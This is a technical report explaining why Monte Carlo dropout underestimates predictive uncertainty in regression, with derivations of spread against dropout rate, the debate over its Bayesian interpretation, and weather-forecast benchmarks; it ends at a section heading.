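# Why Monte Carlo dropout gives overconfident predictive uncertainty, and how the dropout rate trades spread against accuracy

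## What Monte Carlo dropout computes, and what counts as overconfident

Monte Carlo dropout estimates the uncertainty of a neural network that would otherwise return a single number. The user runs the network many times on the same input, each time with a different random part of it switched off, and uses the spread of the outputs to judge how far to trust their average. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the method its name and its theory. It works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining, and remains a common baseline. In regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as temperature or blood pressure, the spread is often much smaller than the network's errors.

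### Dropout in training

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. A network with many weights can also fit the random quirks of its training data, which is called overfitting. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce it.

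For each training example, dropout draws a random mask of zeros and ones, one per unit, and multiplies each unit's value by its entry. The dropout rate p is the probability that a unit's entry is zero, in which case the unit contributes nothing on that step. Dropping units would shrink the sums in the next layer, so software commonly divides the remaining values by 1 − p to keep those sums the same on average.

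A network trained with dropout usually makes its prediction in a single pass with every unit active. The output approximates the average prediction over all dropout masks but does not show how much the predictions vary from mask to mask.

In this report, p always means the probability of dropping a unit. Gal and Ghahramani's formulas use p for the probability of keeping one, so a network that drops a tenth of its units has p = 0.1 in our notation and p = 0.9 in theirs. Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis mostly uses p for the probability of dropping a unit, but one derivation in the chapter *Deep Insights* (2016) uses it for the probability of keeping one, with a footnote about the change.

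### The procedure at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout keeps the masks running after training has ended. For one input x:

1. Draw a mask, with the same rate p as in training.
2. Run x through the thinned network and record the output, ŷ₁.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are T outputs, ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
4. Take their mean as the prediction and their variance as the measure of disagreement.

$$m(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t(x) \qquad\qquad s^2(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y_t(x)-m(x)\big)^2$$

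Each thinned network is a member, the members together form the dropout ensemble, and s, the square root of the variance, is the spread.

Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature and five passes give 21.4, 20.6, 21.2, 20.8 and 21.0 degrees. The mean is 21.0. The deviations from it are 0.4, −0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and their squares average 0.08. The spread is the square root of 0.08, about 0.28 degrees. If the actual temperature is 22.0, the forecast is off by 1.0 degree, about three and a half times the spread.

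Five passes are too few for real use. Gal and Ghahramani ran 1,000 to draw their figures and considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly normal, the spread has a sampling error of about 24 per cent with ten passes and about 7 per cent with a hundred. Dividing by T also makes the variance too small on average, by a fifth at T = 5 and a hundredth at T = 100. More passes reduce both errors but don't correct an overconfident network, because the spread converges to a fixed value that depends on the weights and the dropout rate.

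Where dropout is applied in the network affects what the spread means. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but practitioners often apply it only to a few layers near the output, which treats the remaining weights as known exactly. The input layer can be an exception. In *Uncertainty Quality* (2016), a chapter of his thesis, Gal left dropout off the inputs in a test with a single input variable, because a rate of 0.5 would have left half the sampled networks with no input.

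The other choice is whether the software draws one mask for a whole batch of inputs or a fresh mask for each input. Only a shared mask makes all the outputs in a pass come from the same function. The choice does not affect the mean or spread at any single input, but it does affect the variance of a total, such as a week's rainfall, because fresh masks remove the correlation between the predictions for different days.

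### The Bayesian reading and the noise term

Gal and Ghahramani use Bayesian statistics to explain why differences among the predictions of networks with randomly dropped units should measure uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution given the data. A prediction then averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If weights that fit the data about equally well give different predictions for an input, the prediction for that input is uncertain.

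Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a much simpler distribution. They draw a set of weights from it by starting with the trained weights and, for each unit independently, setting all the weights leading out of that unit to zero with probability p. This is the same as drawing a mask, so each member of the dropout ensemble is one sample from the approximate posterior.

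Gal and Ghahramani base this interpretation on how the network is trained. They fit the simple distribution by minimising its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability model over functions. They then show that this objective, estimated with one random mask per training example and a few approximations, has the same form as the usual dropout loss, which is squared error plus a penalty on large weights. On this interpretation, training with dropout already fits an approximate posterior, though critics dispute that the spread behaves as a posterior's should.

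The theory also yields a predictive variance with a second term, which the procedure above leaves out:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\approx s^2(x)+\frac{1}{\tau}, \qquad\qquad \tau=\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here τ is the model precision (the inverse of the observation noise variance), N is the number of training examples, and λ is the weight decay, which multiplies the penalty for large weights. The prior length-scale l describes how quickly we expect the function to vary. The prior variance of the weights is 1/l², so a short length-scale permits large weights and wiggly functions. Gal and Ghahramani write the formula with p in place of 1 − p because their p is the probability of keeping a unit.

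The formula for τ comes from matching two expressions. With M for the trained weights, the Bayesian objective is

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2+\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 .$$

Dividing by τN turns the first part into the squared-error loss with a factor of 1/(2N) and the second into (1 − p)l²/(2Nτ) times the squared weights. In ordinary training that multiplier is λ, so setting the two equal and solving for τ gives the formula. The derivation in Gal and Ghahramani's appendix explicitly includes the factor of one half in the loss, which is easy to miss in practice. A user who trains on plain mean squared error, without the half, has to halve λ before using the formula.

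The formula converts a weight decay λ and a length-scale l, both chosen by the user, into the noise level they imply, without measuring the noise in the data. With N = 1,000, λ = 0.0001 and l = 1, the implied noise variance 1/τ is 0.22 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.40 at a rate of 0.5 for any data set of that size. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that gave held-out data the highest probability, fixed l at 0.01 for most data sets, and then used the formula in reverse to calculate the weight decay.

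A weight decay chosen only to fit the data closely can make the noise term almost zero. Gal used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on about 200 readings of solar irradiance, which implies a precision of τ = 2,500 l². At l = 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.02 on data scaled to unit size. Gal calls this precision extremely high in a footnote.

Many users leave the noise term out altogether. The basic formula in Lightning UQ Box's *MC-Dropout*, the documentation page of a Python library for uncertainty estimation, is the standard deviation across passes and nothing else. The library also offers a variant in which the network has two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ², so that the noise can differ from input to input. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, a guide from a European measurement-science project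 on optical pulse sensors, recommend the same construction. The total variance is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t(x)-m(x)\big)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2(x),$$

where m(x) is the average of the means μ_t(x). The first term is the squared spread, and the second averages the members' own noise estimates.

### Model uncertainty, noise variance and the meaning of "overconfident"

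Of the two terms, model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty) is uncertainty about the function that links input to target, and more data would reduce it. Noise variance (also called aleatoric uncertainty) is scatter in the target that the inputs cannot explain, such as a thermometer's measurement error. Taking more readings with the same thermometer does not reduce this variance.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. For example, a model of apartment prices that lacks the floor number has to treat the floor's effect on price as noise. If the floor number is added as an input, the model can learn that effect.

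Whether a spread is too small depends on what one compares it with. Write an observation as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the unknown function and ε is noise with variance σ². If ε is independent of the prediction, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean against a new observation is

$$\big(f(x)-m(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The spread covers only uncertainty about f, not the noise in new observations. Suppose the ensemble mean typically misses f by 0.3, the spread is also 0.3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, and all errors are normal. A band of two spreads on either side of the mean contains the true f about 95 per cent of the time, so it is sound as a statement about f. But it is badly overconfident as a forecast of the next measurement, because it contains only about 43 per cent of new observations.

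Real data sets contain y and almost never f, so nearly every test of Monte Carlo dropout compares the spread with errors against observations. The spread can be smaller than these errors because the user omitted the noise or because the members agree too closely about f. Telling these causes apart requires an independent estimate of σ², for example from repeated measurements at the same input or from the instrument's specification. If the mean squared error minus σ² is still well above the average squared spread, the model uncertainty is too small.

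Conversely, a single 1/τ tuned on held-out data can absorb errors that should have appeared as disagreement among the members. The band then has the right width on average, but the part added by 1/τ is equally wide everywhere, so it cannot grow on unfamiliar inputs.

Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the dropout model "is not calibrated", meaning that its stated uncertainty need not match the frequency of its errors. In their example, a prediction with a standard deviation of 5 is unusually uncertain if the model's other standard deviations run from 0.2 to 2, but unusually certain if they run from 10 to 15. They suggest rescaling the uncertainty or judging each value by its rank among the others. But many later users have wanted an interval, in units such as degrees or millimetres of mercury, that contains the true value as often as it should.

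### Measures

In the table, n is the number of test cases, and case i has observation yᵢ, ensemble mean mᵢ and spread sᵢ. F is the predicted cumulative distribution, so F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is z or less.

| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-m_i)^2}$ | Typical size of the error, in the units of the target. Lower is better. |
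| Spread | sᵢ, the standard deviation of the members for one input | Disagreement among members. No value is good or bad until one sets it against the error. |
| Spread-error ratio | Average spread divided by RMSE | 1 is the target. Below 1 means overconfident, above 1 too wide. |
| Coverage | Share of the yᵢ inside their predicted intervals | Should equal the stated level. A 95 per cent interval with 70 per cent coverage is overconfident. |
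| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | $\int (F(z)-\mathbb{1}[y_i\le z])^2\,dz$, averaged over cases | Scores the whole predicted distribution, in the units of the target. Lower is better. |
| Rank histogram | Position of yᵢ among the sorted members, counted over all cases | Flat is the target. A U shape means overconfident, a dome too wide, a slope a biased mean. |

Weather forecasters call the spread-error ratio the spread-skill ratio and describe an overconfident ensemble as underdispersed. The numerator can be the mean spread or the root-mean-square spread. The root-mean-square spread is never smaller than the mean and is better suited to comparison with the RMSE. Some studies use the total standard deviation, which includes noise, instead of the raw spread, so a ratio of 0.3 in one paper and 0.9 in another may describe equally good ensemble members.

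The ratio can also be 1 when the bands are too wide on easy cases and too narrow on hard ones, because the two faults cancel. Harris and colleagues describe a check for this, which sorts the test cases into bins by predicted variance and compares the root mean variance with the RMSE in each bin.

Coverage is calculated from an interval, usually the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, one standard deviation on each side should hold about 68 per cent of the values, and two should hold about 95 per cent. A wide enough interval can reach any coverage, so the average width should be reported too. Measured coverage is also less precise on small test sets. With 100 independent cases and a true coverage of 95 per cent, its standard error is about two percentage points. The coverage formula in the guide by Harris and colleagues needs a correction before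 use. As printed, it tests whether the model's estimate lies in the interval, which is always true when the interval is centred on that estimate. It should test whether the observed value lies in the interval.

Under the CRPS, a temperature forecast of exactly 21.0 degrees, with no uncertainty, scores its absolute error, which is 1.0 when the thermometer shows 22.0. A normal distribution around 21.0 with the raw spread of 0.28 scores 0.84. Adding a noise variance of 0.92 brings the total standard deviation to 1.0 and lowers the score to 0.60. Had the thermometer shown 21.1, the narrow distribution would have scored better than the wide one, with 0.08 against 0.24. The CRPS thus rewards a narrow distribution only when it is centered close to the observed value.

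The expected CRPS is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one, but noise keeps even this minimum above zero. If the noise is normal, the minimum is about 0.56 times the noise standard deviation. A CRPS is therefore meaningful only when compared with another CRPS on the same data. It can also improve because the mean became more accurate while the spread stayed too small, so CRPS alone is not enough to diagnose overconfidence.

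The rank histogram requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In the example, the sorted members are 20.6, 20.8, 21.0, 21.2 and 21.4, so an observation of 22.0 falls in the last of six positions. If observations fall too often in the first and last positions, the histogram is U-shaped. Raw dropout members contain no noise, so noisy observations will tend to fall outside them even when the members represent the uncertainty about f perfectly. A fair test of the full forecast adds a random draw of the noise to each member before sorting.

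## Working out how much spread a dropout rate can produce

At a low dropout rate, the members of the ensemble are nearly identical networks, so their predictions are nearly the same. For a very simple network, the exact spread can be calculated from the dropout rate, the width of the layer and the size of the output. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or their scatter, so the spread can be far too narrow or far too wide, depending on the data set.

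### How far two masks differ

Two masks differ at a unit when one drops it and the other keeps it. If the masks are independent and the dropout rate is p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, two masks therefore differ at about 2 per cent of units when the rate is 0.01, 18 per cent when it is 0.1 and 50 per cent when it is 0.5. In a layer of 500 units, that is about 10, 90 and 250 units.

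Both members also use the same trained weights for any unit they both keep. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes Monte Carlo dropout as an implicit ensemble of networks that share most of their parameters. The survey describes the method's uncertainty estimates as less diverse than those of deep ensembles, which are several networks trained separately from different random starts.

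The effects of the differing units also partly cancel. Suppose every active unit adds the same amount w to the output, and two members differ in D units on average. Each of those units pushes the two predictions apart by w, up or down with equal probability, depending on which member has it. Because the directions are random, the squared gap between the two predictions averages Dw² and not D²w². For two independent draws from any distribution, the squared gap averages twice the variance. With K units in the layer, D is 2Kp(1 − p), so the squared spread is

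$$s^2=\tfrac12\,D\,w^2=Kp(1-p)\,w^2 .$$

If 500 units each add about 0.02, the output is about 10. At p = 0.01, two members differ in about ten units, so their outputs typically differ by 0.063. The spread across members is 0.045, less than half a per cent of the output.

### One layer of equal weights

The value of w depends on training. Verdoja and Kyrki's workshop paper *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2021) calculates it for about the simplest network possible, correcting the optimal weights in Ian Osband's *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016).

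Their network has K weights and no input. Its output f is the sum of the weights that the mask keeps. Training fits f by squared error to a list of numbers with mean Y, so in effect the network estimates Y. Unlike most software, it does not divide the surviving values by 1 − p, so training has to make the weights larger to compensate.

Let all the weights equal w. The number of surviving weights then follows a binomial distribution, which gives f a mean of wK(1 − p) and a variance of w²Kp(1 − p). The expected squared error against Y is the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from Y:

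$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-Y)^2\big]=w^2Kp(1-p)+\big(wK(1-p)-Y\big)^2 .$$

The scatter of the individual targets around Y adds a constant that does not involve w, so it has no influence on the best weight. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w=\frac{Y}{K(1-p)+p},$$

and substituting this back gives the mean and variance of the trained network's output:

$$\mathbb{E}[f]=\frac{K(1-p)\,Y}{K(1-p)+p},\qquad\qquad s^2=\frac{Kp(1-p)\,Y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}.$$

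Assuming equal weights is safe here because, for a given total, equal weights give the smallest variance across masks, and training minimises that variance as part of the loss.

For K = 500 and Y = 10, the formulas give these values:

| Dropout rate | Units that differ between two masks | Trained weight | Spread | Shortfall of the mean below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0202 | 0.045 | 0.0002 |
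| 0.1 | 90 | 0.0222 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 0.0250 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.0399 | 0.45 | 0.020 |

A fifty-fold increase in the rate, from 0.01 to 0.5, makes the spread only ten times as large. When the layer is wide the formula simplifies to

$$s\approx Y\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,K}},$$

so at low rates a user has to quadruple p to double the spread. Width works in the opposite direction. A layer of 50 units at a rate of 0.1 has a spread of 0.47, about the same as a layer of 500 units at a rate of 0.5. A rate that gave a sensible spread in one network is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a network of another width.

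Real networks have unequal weights, but a close relative of the formula still holds if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the output layer is linear. Write c_k(x) for the contribution of unit k to the output, which is its value multiplied by its outgoing weight. With the usual division by 1 − p,

$$s^2(x)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k c_k(x)^2 .$$

A single pass with every unit active gives all the c_k, so in this case the exact spread can be computed without sampling. For dropout in several layers, Houben and colleagues point to methods that also avoid sampling but need further approximations. The sum of squares also shows that a real network's spread need not be proportional to its output, as it is in the equal-weights model. If large positive and negative contributions cancel, the output can be near zero while the spread is wide.

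### Simulations with trained networks

To test the formula, Verdoja and Kyrki trained the one-layer network with 500 weights on two sets of 3,200 random numbers. Both sets had a mean of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. After 600 passes through the data, they drew a million outputs from each trained network to measure the variance.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Variance from the formula | Measured variance | Measured spread |
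|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.50 |

The formula matches the measured variance well for the quiet data but less closely for the noisy data, where the measured variance at p = 0.2 is about 50 per cent larger. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences to sampling noise. But a million draws determine a variance to within a fraction of a per cent, so the noise probably entered during training and left the weights slightly unequal. Weights that vary around their mean by about 0.01 on the quiet data and 0.02 on the noisy data would explain all four measurements. Ten times as much scatter in the data raised the spread by only 8 to 15 per cent, while the true uncertainty about the mean rose tenfold.

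They then trained a small fully connected network with non-linear units, one input and one output on 32,000 examples. In the first task, the targets were scattered around 0.5 at every input. When the output layer had a bias, a constant added to the output that dropout never removes, training set all the weights to zero and the bias to 0.5. Every member then gave the same answer at every input, so there was no spread at any dropout rate. Without the output bias, the network had a constant spread, which was larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.2.

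Networks normally have an output bias, which changes how much spread dropout produces. Without one, the spread depends on where the target's scale puts zero. Suppose the one-layer network at p = 0.2 predicts temperatures. A mean of 10 degrees Celsius gives a spread of 0.22 degrees, but the same temperature in kelvin, about 283, gives a spread of 6.3 degrees. An output bias prevents this by absorbing the constant part of the target. The spread then depends on how far the units subject to dropout have to move the output away from the bias, and so, roughly, on how far a prediction lies from the average.

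In a second set of experiments, Verdoja and Kyrki trained the network without an output bias on several noise-free functions, with equally plentiful data at every input. The uncertainty band was still wider wherever the function's value was larger. They had seen the same effect degrade uncertainty estimates in an earlier robotics project. The effect is strongest when dropout sits just before the last linear layer, and non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken it. For targets that vary widely in size, they suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers.

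### The spread compared with the true uncertainty

Estimating an average is a useful test case because we know the correct uncertainty. The mean of n independent readings with noise σ has an uncertainty of σ/√n, which is 0.018 for the quiet data set (σ = 1, n = 3,200).

At p = 0.2 the dropout spread is 0.22. This is more than twelve times too wide for the uncertainty in the mean, but much too narrow for a new reading, which typically differs from the mean by 1.0. If the noise is normal, a band of two spreads on either side contains only about 35 per cent of new readings, rather than the 95 per cent a reader would expect.

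Setting the approximate squared spread, pY²/((1 − p)K), equal to σ²/n gives the rate at which the spread would match the uncertainty of the mean:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\approx\frac{K\sigma^2}{nY^2}.$$

For the quiet data, the right-hand side is 500 × 1 / (3,200 × 100), and both it and the matching rate are about 0.0016. At that rate, a mask would drop fewer than one of the 500 units on average. For the noisy data, σ² is 100 and the right-hand side is 0.156, which gives a rate of 0.135. The matching rates differ by a factor of nearly 90, even though the two data sets have the same size and mean and the networks are identical. Cutting the quiet data from 3,200 readings to 32 would also raise its matching rate to 0.135.

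For the raw spread to cover new readings in the quiet data without a separate noise term, the dropout rate would need to be about 0.84. Covering noise with mask variation therefore takes far more dropout than covering uncertainty about the function.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a deep network, but it agrees in direction with Gal's observation in *Deep Insights* that larger models need a higher dropout rate. The formula also shows that tuning cannot always find one rate that fits every input. If the output is 2 for some inputs and 10 for others, with the same noise and the same amount of data, the matching value of p/(1 − p) differs by a factor of 25 between them.

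### Why training works against the spread

For any network trained on squared error, the error of a randomly chosen member splits into two parts. For an input with target y, where m is the mean prediction over all masks,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mask}}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=(y-m)^2+s^2 .$$

Dropout training minimises the left-hand side, summed over the training examples. Each unit of squared spread adds as much to the loss as a unit of squared error in the mean, so training reduces the spread wherever it can do so without raising the squared error of the mean by more. In the experiment with the noisy constant, the output bias could fit the average perfectly with no spread, and training converged to that solution. Some alternative losses reward spread that matches the errors, but ordinary squared error only penalises it.

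In linear regression the split takes a familiar form. Let x_nj be the value of input j in example n, drop each input with probability p, and divide the survivors by 1 − p. The loss averaged over masks is then

$$\sum_n\Big(y_n-\sum_j x_{nj}w_j\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_n x_{nj}^2 .$$

The second term is the total squared spread over the training set. It is also a ridge penalty, which is a penalty on squared weights, like weight decay. Its coefficient is p/(1 − p), which is 0.01 at a rate of 0.01, 0.11 at 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues established this link for linear regression in *Dropout* (2014). *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) extends it approximately to a wider family of models that includes logistic regression, where the penalty is lighter on rare but useful inputs.

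The dropout penalty grows with the data because the sum of x_nj² runs over all the examples. It keeps the same weight relative to the squared error, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty of fixed size loses influence as examples accumulate. At a fixed dropout rate, more data therefore removes neither the spread nor the bias.

A network with a single unit shows the cost most clearly. With K = 1, Verdoja and Kyrki's formulas reduce to a mean of (1 − p)Y and a variance of p(1 − p)Y². The prediction therefore falls short by pY, and the spread is

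$$s=Y\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

If Y is 10, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a bias of 1 and a spread of 3. At 0.5, both are 5. At 0.8, the bias rises to 8 and the spread falls to 4. The spread peaks at p = 0.5, so raising the rate further makes the prediction less accurate and more confident.

This can happen in practice at the input layer when there is only one input variable. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), the web page that introduces Gal's thesis, describes earlier pictures in which a dropout rate of 0.1 gave each sampled function a one-in-ten chance of being zero everywhere.

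The spread peaks at a higher dropout rate in wider layers. For K equal units, the peak is at p = K/(K + 1), which is 0.91 for ten units and 0.998 for 500. At the peak, the bias and the spread both equal half of Y. The table gives bias and spread as percentages of Y.

| Dropout rate | One unit: bias / spread | Ten units: bias / spread | 500 units: bias / spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 / 30 | 1.1 / 10 | 0.02 / 1.5 |
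| 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 9 / 29 | 0.2 / 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 / 30 | 47 / 50 | 1.8 / 13 |

On these figures, a wide toy network could raise its dropout rate with almost no loss of accuracy, because it only has to produce a constant and all 500 units can represent that equally well. In a real network, many details of the function depend on a few units or on small differences between units, and dropout damages those details first.

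In linear regression, dropout can shrink the response to some combinations of inputs much more than others. Take two inputs, both scaled to unit variance, with a correlation of 0.9. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the penalty shrinks the model's response to their sum by about 6 per cent and its response to their difference by about 53 per cent. Both inputs carry information about the sum, so one can substitute for the other, but the difference is lost when the mask removes either input. More generally, Gal notes in *Deep Insights* that dropout makes linear regression less sensitive to inputs that duplicate one another. If the true relationship depends on such a difference, even a dropout rate that adds little spread reduces accuracy.

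The ridge formula is exact only for the loss averaged over all masks. In practice, training draws one mask at a time, and Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) cite experiments in which the resulting noise in the weight updates had a further regularising effect that the formula does not include. In deep networks the penalty also depends on the targets and does not always grow with the rate. Squared error still splits into bias and spread in these networks, but only experiments can show how much a given increase in the rate will reduce accuracy.

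### The dispute over whether the result is Bayesian

A Bayesian posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not. Verdoja and Kyrki's corrected formula confirms this for the one-layer network, since it does not contain n, the number of data points.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a version of this result for any architecture and any loss. Training with dropout minimises a loss averaged over the data, plus a regulariser. Copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the trained weights and the distribution of predictions stay the same. A program that learns by trial and error and relies on dropout for its uncertainty therefore gets the same uncertainty from one observation as from a thousand identical ones, and may keep exploring options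 whose value is already clear from the data.

They call the result "somewhat contrived", and it does depend on keeping the regulariser fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, weight decay should fall as the number of examples rises. This would change the trained weights somewhat but not the masks, and in the one-layer network, which has no weight decay, the masks alone keep the spread from shrinking.

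Gal largely accepts the point for a fixed rate. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), which thanks Osband for the discussions that led to it, calls the fixed rate a degeneracy. With p fixed, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and a network with very small weights cannot fit the data. The paper's remedy is to tune the rate for each data set or to learn it along with the weights during training.

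Theory supports this remedy in the simple case of Bayesian linear regression. Gal shows in *Deep Insights* that the best dropout rate under the Bayesian objective goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. The distribution then collapses onto a single set of weights, as a true posterior would. The matching rate for the one-layer network also goes to zero, in proportion to 1/n.

Osband and colleagues grant that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in the long run, but object that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. Proofs about unlimited data don't establish either for a few thousand examples, so experiments are needed to find out how learned rates behave.

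In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make a separate criticism, that the approximate posterior consists of a finite number of isolated points because P droppable weights allow only 2^P masks. They tested this on a regression problem with a known exact answer. The true function was a sum of ten bell-shaped curves with random heights, and the observations had noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Dropout on the ten weights yields 1,024 possible functions. None of them was the true function, so it had a probability of zero under dropout. Every Gaussian approximation they tried gave it a positive probability density.

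Giving the true weights zero probability need not make predictions much worse. Rounding a perfect posterior to a fine grid of points would almost certainly leave the true weights between the points, yet the predictions would hardly change. Le Folgoc and colleagues have a stronger argument about where the points lie. A single trained set of weights fixes all 1,024 positions, because each mask replaces some of those weights with zero. The scatter of the functions thus comes from the design of dropout, and the data cannot widen or narrow it independently of those weights. This agrees with the one-layer calculation, in which the data affect the spread only through Y.

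The isolated points also make the Kullback–Leibler divergence in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation infinite, because it is measured against a continuous distribution. It is infinite whatever the weights are, so changing them cannot reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Dropout* (2018), which Ghahramani co-wrote, concludes that the objective is ill-defined for this reason.

Gal had described two ways around the difficulty in *Deep Insights*. One replaces each point with a very narrow normal distribution, but the bound he optimises becomes looser as the distributions get narrower. The other restricts the prior to the finite set of numbers a computer can represent, so that both distributions consist of points and the divergence is finite. These repairs give the training objective a meaning, but they do not make the spread at a fixed rate depend on the amount of data.

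The two sides come closest to agreeing on whether the dropout rate p is part of the model. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a change to the Bayesian model itself. The user, they say, adopts a prior under which each weight is absent with probability p, and the method draws masks from that prior without updating them on the data. Gal's thesis reports a set of experiments in which the Bayesian objective was higher at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, even though held-out data had a higher probability with no dropout. One of his four candidate explanations was that the dropout rate is part of the model and the objective can't be expected to fit it.

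If so, a user who fixes p = 0.1 before training also fixes much of the spread, and has to compare that spread with errors on held-out data to check whether it is the right size.

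## What happens to spread and error when the rate is raised

A user can raise the dropout rate p by retraining the network at the new rate, or by keeping the trained weights and dropping more units only at prediction time. Retraining lets the weights adapt, which protects accuracy but also suppresses some of the added spread. With fixed weights, the spread grows roughly as the square root of p/(1 − p), but the network wasn't trained with that many units missing. In published experiments, retrained networks usually lost accuracy before their spread became as large as their errors, and networks trained without dropout tolerated only tiny rates.

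### Weather networks trained at four rates

In *WeatherBench Probability*, Garg, Rasp and Thuerey (2022) trained a deep convolutional network to forecast weather three days ahead. They retrained it at several dropout rates and scored each version as a probability forecast. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model, on a coarse grid with points about 600 km apart at the equator. They trained the network on data from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on 2017 and 2018.

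They trained versions at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and drew 50 members from each, to match the size of the ensemble run by the European weather centre ECMWF. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, with the CRPS as its loss. The table gives their results for dropout at 0.1, the Gaussian network and a single forecast with no uncertainty. Geopotential at 500 hPa measures how high the 500 hPa pressure surface lies, and the 850 hPa level is about 1.5 km up.

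| | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Temperature, 2 m (K) | Six-hour rain (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, dropout | 313 | 1.80 | 1.52 | 2.2 |
| RMSE, Gaussian | 315 | 1.82 | 1.55 | – |
| Spread-error ratio, dropout | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Spread-error ratio, Gaussian | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | – |
| CRPS, dropout | 155.7 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| CRPS, Gaussian | 142.7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | – |
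| CRPS, single forecast | 194.9 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

An error of 313 m²/s² is about 32 metres in the height of the pressure surface. With a spread-to-error ratio of 0.40 and normal errors, a band of two spreads on either side of the mean would contain about 58 per cent of the outcomes instead of 95. The rank histograms were strongly U-shaped for all four variables. Dropout still cut the CRPS for geopotential by a fifth compared with the single forecast, because even a narrow distribution scores better than a single value. It hardly changed the error, which was 313.0 for the mean and 313.7 for the single forecast.

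Both the error and the CRPS were lowest at a dropout rate of 0.1. Above that rate, the spread-error ratio improved slightly, but the error and the CRPS became much worse. Garg and colleagues plotted this comparison for geopotential and reported similar behaviour for the other variables.

The ratio of spread to error changed little, even though raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the spread in the formula for a wide layer with a fixed output. If the error had stayed at 313, tripling the spread would have raised the ratio from 0.40 to 1.2. But the error grew, which offset part of any increase in spread. Training probably also limited the spread, because it penalizes disagreement more heavily at a higher rate.

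In an earlier weather study, *Combining Distribution-Based Neural Networks to Predict Weather Forecast Probabilities*, Clare, Jamil and Morcrette (2021) used a single dropout rate of 0.1 in training and prediction, with 32 members. They averaged the members' distributions, each of which gave probabilities for 100 bins of geopotential or temperature. The average had a clearly lower error than one masked run or a network without dropout.

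The ensemble mean is more accurate than a single masked run because a single run's squared error includes spread as well as bias. When the ratio of spread to the ensemble mean's error is 0.40, a single run's error is about 8 per cent larger than the mean's, whether or not 0.40 is the right amount of spread. Clare and colleagues also compared spread with error, and judged the technique appropriate while conceding that the ensemble was imperfect. Garg and colleagues described their own results as consistent with Clare and colleagues' study, and called their own spread severely too small.

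### How much of the missing width is noise

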